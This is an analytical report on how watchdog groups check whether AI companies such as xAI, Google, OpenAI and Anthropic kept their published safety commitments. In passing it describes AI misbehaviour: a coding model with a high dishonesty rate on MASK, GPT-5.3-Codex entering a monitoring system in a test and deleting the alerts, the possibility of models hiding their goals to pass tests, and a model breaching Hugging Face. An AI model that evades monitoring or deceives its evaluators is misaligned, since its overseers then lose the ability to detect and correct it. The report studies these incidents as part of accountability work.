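xAI had a better defence that it did not use. The last part of the framework, on deployment decisions, allows that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A coding model could count as a type of release. The introduction to the framework also describes its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize".

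This defence has two weaknesses. The framework's example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that xAI releases only to trusted parties, because the model would help defenders more than attackers. But Grok Code Fast 1 was available through xAI's business service and other companies' products, and the card doesn't compare its benefits and risks. The clause would also make the threshold meaningless if xAI could invoke it after any failed test without showing its reasoning. xAI clearly missed its own condition for deployment. It probably broke its framework too, though that depends on how much freedom the clause gives it.

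AI Lab Watch spotted the problem by comparing the two documents. The Information reported it about a month after the launch, the same week California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told the publication it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI had published the damaging number, but someone who read only the card would not have known that it violated the policy. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the breach had no consequences under that law.

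### What became of the threshold

According to Gallagher, xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but places it just below the threshold, so the figure is apparently the dishonesty rate.

A score of 49% barely meets the condition. On a 1,000-question test, chance in the choice of questions could easily move a score near 50% by three percentage points in either direction. But the framework has no safety margin, so a launch check should still record a pass.

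Stein-Perlman argues that even a comfortable pass would prove little. MASK tests whether a model lies when its instructions push it towards a particular answer, which is not closely related to whether it would pursue its own goals. A model with hidden goals might behave honestly in tests to gain people's trust. Stein-Perlman also considers a limit of 50% far too high, and points out that the score would become less informative if xAI trained its models to improve it.

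If Stein-Perlman is right, the 71.9% is good evidence that xAI did not follow its own rules, but not that the model was dangerous. Another result in the same card looks more worrying. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% on a test of practical virology, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI's framework has no threshold for that test, so the result did not break any rule. xAI relied on filters to block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry.

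The threshold lasted less than a year:

- xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the MASK condition word for word, along with the clause about benefits outweighing risks. xAI wrote this version to comply with SB 53, so from January 2026 a repeat of the Grok Code Fast 1 launch could have raised a legal question.
- xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, no longer mentions MASK and sets no numerical limit on dishonesty or on answers to restricted questions. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence.

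A checker can still hold xAI to some duties under the 2026 framework. xAI has to evaluate a model before releasing it to the public and carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. But it promises only to document the results of that process, not to publish them. If xAI released a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% today, an outsider could no longer point to a numerical limit that the model had exceeded.

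### Grok 4 and the missing card

Grok 4 came out six weeks before the August framework. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported on 10 July that the model was available to users immediately, so there was no trial period to make the launch date unclear. xAI could hardly have argued that Grok 4 was not a frontier model, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, because Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously".

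The software developer Simon Willison noted the same day that the model had no card. It still had none a week later, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would be released.

A checker had few rules to apply, because xAI had not signed the White House commitments and its own framework was still a February draft, which Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders. According to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, xAI had missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version, as The Midas Project pointed out at the time.

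Nolan therefore relied on the Seoul commitments, in which xAI had agreed to disclose what its models could do, which uses were inappropriate, and how it had assessed the risks. This promise is weak because it has no deadline. xAI published a card dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. A strict reader could say that xAI kept the promise late, or even that it was never late. But for those six weeks the public was using the model without the information the promise was meant to provide.

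In July a checker could establish only that xAI had published no test results for Grok 4, not that it had skipped testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered what the tests were and whether xAI had done them properly.

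### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late card

Google's case is more complicated, because it released the same model in stages and gave several explanations. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a campaign group, has the most detailed timeline. Together with Fortune's reporting, it gives these dates:

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use, with no safety report |
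| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Explained that it had not published a card because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview with a six-page model card |
| 28 April | Added a mention of outside testers to the card, without naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer report |
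| 29 August | Told Fortune that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model |

Critics relied on three pledges, all quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025): the White House commitments of July 2023, a G7 code of conduct agreed later that year, and the Seoul commitments. The White House pledge fits best because it was a promise to publish safety reports on major public releases that advanced the state of the art. Google had boasted that its model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could not easily argue that the pledge did not apply.

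None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote includes a deadline. Google called the charge that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish one fuller report for each family of models. If the commitments allow a report at any time, Google is right. But a safety report is much less useful to people who are already using the model, and other developers usually publish theirs at launch. SB 53 has since required large developers to publish their risk summaries when they deploy a model.

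The weaker of PauseAI's two charges under the Seoul commitments is that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because its first report came late and did not mention outside testing. A late report doesn't prove a late assessment, and the Seoul text calls for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, suspected that Google had not finished testing, but suggested that it might instead have finished and been holding back the results until the model was available to all its users. An outsider could not tell which was true.

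PauseAI also charges that Google explicitly broke its promise to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help assess its models. Google could have kept this promise by saying that no government had tested the model. When Fortune asked about the British and American institutes, Google did not answer.

Sixty British lawmakers later signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had also told Time magazine that it shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. So Google eventually explained part of what it had promised to, but to journalists, about five months after the launch.

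The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish its safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. With those three changes, a watchdog could check a Gemini launch mostly by comparing dates.

### Common errors

It is easy to use the wrong version of the rules when a company changes them as often as xAI, which had four versions in 17 months. xAI adopted the MASK limit six weeks after it launched Grok 4, so applying that limit to the launch would be a mistake. Companies' own lists of changes may also be unreliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the list in OpenAI's 2025 framework is incomplete. It is safer to compare the old and new texts directly.

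Staged releases cause mistakes about dates. Google released the Experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, then released the Preview and the model card on 16 April. The card was 22 days late if the Experimental version counts as the launch, but on time if the Preview does. The earlier date is better, because anyone could use the model from that day and, according to PauseAI, the two versions were essentially the same. If Google had given the Experimental version only to a few selected testers, the later date would be fairer. A checker should also confirm which version a card covers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, for example, gives benchmark results for the Preview.

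A document may also exist somewhere the checker hasn't looked. Google published its longer report on Gemini 2.5 separately from the model card. After Grok 4 repeated offensive material from the internet, xAI changed the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI also renamed its framework between August and December 2025, so a search for the old title could miss the new version. A single email asking the company where a document is can prevent a false accusation.

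Companies sometimes edit documents after publishing them, which causes the hardest error to avoid. PauseAI had links to archived copies of Google's card from 17 April and 2 May, so it could show that Google had added the outside testers. Stein-Perlman caught a similar change at xAI. The first version of the Grok 4 card named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of the model's hacking skills. A day or two later xAI removed the name without announcing the change, kept the claim that outsiders had tested the model, and left the date on the card as 20 August. Two careful checkers could therefore have read different versions with the same date and disagreed about whether xAI had named its tester, and they would have needed an archived copy to show that each had described their version correctly.

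## Deciding cases where the wording is unclear or has changed

A grader with the right version of a company's rules and an archived system card may still be unable to say whether the company broke a promise, because people interpret the promise differently. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google each released a model that set off such a dispute. Anthropic dropped one of its main promises the same month, so graders also had to decide which version of its policy to apply.

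### OpenAI's rule on misaligned models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. A High model removes the bottlenecks that limit large hacking operations, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High as a precaution.

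The rules for a High model come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. A table in the framework describes each risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity capability, one listed safeguard requires protections "against misalignment" that meet OpenAI's High standard. It applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to an appendix for details.

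A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's wishes. The item is about OpenAI's internal use of the model, because a model that is good at hacking might be able to break out of the company's controls while staff are using it.

The item doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the other column, which describes the risk. OpenAI wrote there that a model with this capability that could also bypass its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction.

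OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" this rule's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High model needed the misalignment safeguards before internal use. It said the "intended meaning" was that a model needs them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

### The allegation and OpenAI's reply

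The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required, and that SB 53 had made the framework legally binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

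OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It repeated that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said The Midas Project had misread it. The model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, which measure related skills, and OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

That group's agreement is weak evidence for an outsider because, under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. The Future of Life Institute has since recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group.

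Several outside readers sided with The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed.

Zach Stein-Perlman is a better source, having examined the rule ten months earlier, when no launch depended on the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". Stein-Perlman was a harsh critic of OpenAI, so these doubts are good evidence that the company didn't invent the ambiguity to excuse a launch.

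### Testing both readings against the text

The layout of the table favours The Midas Project's reading. OpenAI used one column to explain why a capability is dangerous and the other to list its safeguards, and it mentioned autonomy only in the explanation. It limited the safeguard to "large-scale internal deployment" and could have added autonomy as a condition in the same place.

The appendix on misaligned models also supports The Midas Project's reading. In it, OpenAI listed five kinds of claim that could show its safeguards were good enough. One is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. Under the appendix, then, showing a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, whereas OpenAI later read a lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement doesn't apply.

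This difference matters most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. The appendix requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks the ability, while the later reading lets OpenAI go ahead unless someone finds that the model has it.

Apart from the description of the risk, the best support for OpenAI's position comes from a separate table of "research categories", capabilities that it was still learning to measure. For long-range autonomy, the "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capability in any tracked area. This suggests that OpenAI saw the danger as coming from autonomy and High capability together. But that entry already covers autonomous models that are good at hacking, so the safeguard in the cybersecurity row would add little if it also depended on autonomy.

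The Midas Project's reading is therefore better. The text is confusing enough that a careful reader could hesitate, as Stein-Perlman did, but OpenAI's reading requires moving a condition from one column to another.

### Was the model autonomous?

OpenAI's reading only helps the company if GPT-5.3-Codex really lacked long-range autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed:

- **Simulated attacks.** The model completed 12 of 15 exercises in which it had to attack a network from start to finish. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the simulated networks were easier than well-defended real ones.
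- **Evading monitoring.** In one exercise the model set off alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. It had been told to attack the network, so this is evidence of what it could do, not of what it would choose to do.
- **Long tasks.** Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours.
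- **Complex scenarios.** The security company Irregular gave it a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out an attack in several stages. It solved none of them.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold. The fairest conclusion is that the company didn't know whether the model had this ability.

OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability when it couldn't rule that out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy when it couldn't measure autonomy properly. If it had been equally cautious about both, the model would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

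OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex for five months, and the results suggested that the model was unlikely to act against the company's wishes. But the system reviewed the model's actions after the fact, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI accepted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It might have satisfied the rule another way, perhaps by making a full case that the model was well aligned, but in the system card it argued that the rule did not apply.

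A watchdog can therefore say that OpenAI probably broke its framework, but it is up to the state to decide whether OpenAI broke SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. An investigation could thus be under way without the public knowing, and the office's silence would not mean it had cleared OpenAI.

### Has OpenAI reworded the rule?

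OpenAI has changed the document that counts under SB 53, but it had apparently not published the clearer wording it promised by late November 2026. The main events were:

- **28 May.** OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company names it as its framework under the California law.
- **18 August.** OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the one above High.
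- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed the Critical rating, still using the existing framework.
- **28 September.** In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning its newer precautions during training.
- **18 November.** It described its current safeguards, including alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

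A similar complaint would be much less likely to succeed in court under the May document. Its second tier for hacking covers almost the same abilities as the old High level, but no rule requires safeguards against misalignment at that tier. Instead, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and to keep risks at acceptable levels. It calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. A watchdog can still hold OpenAI to those practices, but would struggle to argue that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow them.

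The Hugging Face breach shows that the risk behind the disputed rule was real, although it involved a different model and so doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the runs, in training and elsewhere, in which models could use tools. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

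Astra also raises a new question of wording. For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. But it let some training and testing of Astra continue under stricter security. A grader would have to decide whether "halt" covers all work on the model, and whether the rule applied in August, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected, but did not promise, to update the document before any model reached that level, and it did not do so.

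### Google and the meaning of "material"

Google's dispute is over a word that the company left undefined. According to Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

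In ordinary language, that is a material increase. The share of the test that the model got wrong fell from 68.9% to 15.4%. Google could object that the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro, since the mode is built for hard problems, or that a high score on reasoning puzzles doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous. But the passage refers to performance in general, and a new evaluation is partly meant to find out whether a more capable model is also more dangerous.

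The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

The later answer makes the earlier one less convincing, because if the old evaluations covered the update, it is unclear why Google needed more evaluations to confirm that it was safe. Both answers could still be true, since a company can run tests that it doesn't think it needs.

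A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of an older one. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Google could have settled the question by naming the exact model behind the update.

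The passage in the framework covers carrying out evaluations, not publishing them, so Google kept that promise if its later answer is true. Any duty to publish must come from elsewhere, such as SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries for a new frontier model, which would depend on whether Gallagher is right about the model. The evidence supports a finding that the update triggered new evaluations and that outsiders can't check whether Google did them properly, but not that Google skipped them.

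### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is clearly worded. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave one reason. Gallagher quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could be forced into a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky considered this pressure real, but he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under it.

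If Karnofsky is right, a strict promise can make a company's tests less trustworthy. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits this concern, since OpenAI's judgement that the model lacked autonomy exempted the company from a requirement it was not ready to meet. One remedy is to drop the promise, and another is to let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a simpler reason. He told Time magazine that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". By this argument, if Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, the world might face the same risks without a more careful company at the front.

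Critics answer that a promise was never worth much if it lasts only until it becomes burdensome. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind frontier AI would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, even at a company that started out caring about safety. Gallagher largely accepts this account of the pressure. She concludes that the old requirements failed because they applied to Anthropic alone, so the remedy is to bind every company.

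Anthropic and its rivals have since endorsed a weaker idea. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced support for an option to slow or pause frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each would act only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies haven't defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would judge. A grader can hardly catch a company breaking such a promise, because the conditions may never be met.

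### Two documents for one company

Before Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had already separated the policy from its legal duties. Gallagher notes that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and suggested that the law would make every company explain how it evaluates and reduces risks. But Anthropic used the thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and left the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

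There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If the state could fine Anthropic for breaking any promise in its safety policy, the company's lawyers would want to remove the most ambitious promises. A separate compliance document lets the company experiment and promise more in its safety policy than the law requires. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it made the same split in May.

The drawback is that only the promises with little detail are legally enforceable. The split also failed to protect Anthropic's ambitious promise, which the company dropped about two months later. Gallagher worries that if the company with the best reputation for safety responds to a law by committing to as little as possible, the rest of the industry will do the same.

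### Which version to grade

Suppose a company has promised to pause if its model reaches a certain level of danger. It deletes the promise in February, and the model reaches that level in March. A grader who compares the company's conduct with the policy in force in March will find no violation. One who grades the policy itself will score the new version lower than the old one, and one who compares the two versions will report that the company withdrew the promise a month before it would have applied.

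Watchtower does the first and last of these. Its analyses of violations use the rules in force at the time of a release, which is the only fair basis for accusing a company of breaking its word. But a company can avoid such a finding by changing its rules before the release, so The Midas Project also records those changes. The date of a change matters a great deal. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic once narrowed its security standard to exclude many insiders just before it had to meet that standard. This looks worse than the same change would have a year earlier.

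SaferAI grades the text of a framework against a fixed standard. This makes it easy to compare companies, and a company that never promised anything gains no advantage over one that promised and then retreated. But a major reversal, such as dropping the pause commitment, may hardly affect the total score, and a company could make up the lost points by adding detail elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a panel that considers the change along with everything else. In July 2026, its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for a "moving goalpost" on pausing, which they said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI urged Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its own "backsliding". It found that OpenAI and Meta had retreated too, but its main recommendations for them don't mention the subject.

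Despite the criticism, Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01, and its B- for safety frameworks was still the best of the nine companies. Readers can't tell from the published grades whether the reviewers marked Anthropic down for the retreat but gave it credit for improvements elsewhere, or thought its weakened policy was still better than its rivals'.

Grading the change also has a drawback, because only a company that made a strong promise can retreat from it. Mistral has no published framework, so it could not have weakened one. If watchdogs give retreats far more attention than missing promises, a cautious company will learn to promise nothing. A scorecard can avoid this by publishing the change next to a grade for the current text, so that readers see that Anthropic has promised less than before but still promises more than most developers.

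### Rules for reading an unclear promise

When the wording itself is in doubt, a watchdog can read it literally, look to its stated purpose or count any doubt against the company that wrote it. These rules give different results in the February disputes:

| Rule | OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex | Google and Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Literal text | OpenAI needed the safeguards, however autonomous the model was | Google had to run new evaluations, but not publish them |
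| Stated purpose | OpenAI needed the safeguards if the model could act alone for long periods, which its tests could not settle | Google had to run new evaluations if the update might bring new dangers |
| Doubt counts against the drafter | OpenAI needed the safeguards | Google had to run new evaluations, because it had left "material" undefined |

Literal reading is the easiest rule to apply consistently, and anyone with the document can check the result. However, a verdict may depend on an accident of drafting, and the rule favours companies that write escape clauses. xAI described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", so a strictly literal reader would find it hard to judge xAI in breach of them, while a company that wrote "require" could be judged in breach because of a misplaced phrase.

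Reading a commitment for its purpose avoids verdicts that make no practical sense. OpenAI's argument is strongest here, because its April 2025 description of the risk mentioned autonomy. But a company knows its own intentions better than anyone else and can describe them however suits it once a dispute begins. OpenAI published its "intended meaning" on the same day as the model that depended on it. A watchdog can guard against this by accepting only purposes that the company wrote down beforehand. Even then, the purpose may not settle the case. OpenAI wanted to keep its ability to monitor and contain its models, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for proof that a model is autonomous.

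Courts often apply the third rule to contracts under the name *contra proferentem*, reading an unclear term against the party that drafted it. The reasoning fits safety frameworks well, because the company wrote every word and could easily have been clearer. But the rule gives companies another reason to write "may" instead of "will", which SaferAI's lower scores for discretionary language only partly offset. A court may also be reluctant to use the rule when the result would be a fine, since courts often give the benefit of the doubt to someone facing a penalty. And the rule resolves only doubts about wording, so it doesn't help a watchdog determine which model was running behind Deep Think.

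It is better to settle the meaning of unclear wording before a launch depends on it. Stein-Perlman pointed out the unclear passage in OpenAI's framework the day it was published. If OpenAI had answered then, it would have had to choose a reading without knowing which one would suit GPT-5.3-Codex.

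## How developers respond to being graded

Since 2024, AI developers have responded to bad grades by cooperating with the grader, disputing the result, correcting a mistake, saying nothing, changing what they do, and attacking the critic. Several are now more willing to answer questions before the grading than to discuss the result afterwards.

### Who answers FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has sent companies a survey for every edition of its AI Safety Index:

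| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Sent links only | No | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Sent links only | No | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Sent links only | No | No | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
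| DeepSeek | Not graded | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No |
| **Total** | **2 of 6** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 9** |

One entry, Z.ai's for December 2025, is an inference. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that five companies answered the survey for that edition, including every American company except Meta. The fifth was almost certainly Z.ai, because it was the only Chinese company to answer the surveys for the other three editions.

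Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that the higher turnout "shows that they care". Other explanations are less flattering. FLI cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition, so it takes much less work. Answering also helps a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reports that companies that did not engage with the first survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain. That lowers the overall score by only about 0.05 points, but avoiding it takes nothing except staff time. Turnout also stayed at five companies between the last two editions, because Meta joined as xAI dropped out.

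xAI's answers to the first survey show how little participation proves. Asked whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, xAI replied "Not E's style", presumably a reference to Elon Musk. Asked about internal audit, someone called Dan, apparently the company's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, wrote that he looked around and went to "various random meetings to see what's happening". xAI also reported having no full-time experts in cybersecurity for frontier AI in February 2024, while Zhipu reported 50.

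xAI got a C for transparency and communication in that edition, level with Zhipu and above the other four companies. Anthropic, which had sent FLI a long list of published documents, got a D+. xAI had been franker than its rivals about how little it had in place, and its failing grade for risk assessment was a better guide to its safety practices.

### What the answers revealed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) prints that year's answers in full. They include several facts that a reader of the companies' main safety documents could easily miss.

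OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. FLI later recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities. Google DeepMind pointed to its framework, in which it says it "aims" to share such information with governments where appropriate. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights that injures someone, but a dangerous test result is not by itself one of the listed incidents.

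OpenAI also said that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The tests therefore came too late to prevent any harm that internal use had already caused.

When asked about its outside testers, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it. It did not list three others, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Google DeepMind said it pays testers but does not make the payment conditional on their conclusions. A reader who sees "external testing" in a system card would want to know whether the testers were paid, even though payment doesn't make a test worthless.

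When asked about Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to the model after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary on the model card. It still chose the option for companies that describe all such changes in their documentation, saying that its fuller reports contain more detail, as the Gemini 3 Pro report did.

The survey also asked how far the companies had carried out their safety frameworks. The answers don't match the order of FLI's grades:

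| Company | Its own description of its framework |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No official framework published yet |

OpenAI's modest answer is more informative than Google DeepMind's confident one. FLI can't verify either, but a company has little reason to invent an answer that makes it look worse. OpenAI did not explain which parts were unfinished, so a grader can't conclude from the answer that OpenAI broke a particular rule.

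The survey is limited as a way to uncover what companies keep secret. FLI publishes the responses, so it tells companies not to include anything confidential. It also lets them skip questions, so a company can hide a problem by not answering.

### Disputing the grade, or ignoring it

When journalists ask about a grade, companies usually describe their safety work in general terms. After FLI and SaferAI both published ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the reports did not take all of its safety efforts into account. This is a fair criticism of SaferAI, which grades only the text of a framework. Google DeepMind could have described its other efforts in FLI's survey, but it had not answered the survey for that edition.

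The Reuters article *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) includes developers' replies from when the December 2025 edition came out. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities". OpenAI said it shared its frameworks and research, invested heavily in safety and tested its models rigorously. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond.

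In the quoted replies, no company named an indicator that it thought FLI had got wrong. The companies may have found no errors, or they may have thought that arguing over details would only draw attention to a bad grade. Two of the five companies that ignored Reuters (Anthropic and almost certainly Z.ai) had answered the survey, so a company that doesn't respond to the press may still respond to the grader.

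Mistral made a more substantial objection in July 2026, after coming last. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models. Mistral releases model weights for anyone to download, and argued that its business customers can add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

This is partly right, because one of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) indicators covers protection against fine-tuning, or further training, that removes a model's safeguards. A company has much less control over fine-tuning once its model's weights are public. But most of FLI's criticisms of Mistral were about its lack of a safety framework, its weak results on safety benchmarks and leaders who played down severe risks. Mistral could have published a framework without closing its models, and had promised in Seoul to publish one. DeepSeek,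 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

In 2025, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, which AI Lab Watch had graded, asked in a comment thread why the site used so many numbers. He was not replying on the company's behalf. Companies have engaged more closely with the text of their promises in individual disputes, such as those over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, probably because an accusation of breaking a rule is harder to answer with a general statement about safety.

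### OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project

The harshest response to any of these groups came in 2025, when OpenAI used a lawsuit to subpoena The Midas Project, which was not a party to the case. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, was suing the company over its move away from its original nonprofit structure.

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, described the demand on X that October. OpenAI wanted documents about its governance and investors, and a list of the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others the group had talked to about the company's restructuring. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, had received subpoenas.

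OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that several organisations had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. Johnston replied that Musk did not fund The Midas Project, and that OpenAI could simply have asked. He saw the breadth of the demand as an attempt to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the demand "doesn't seem great".

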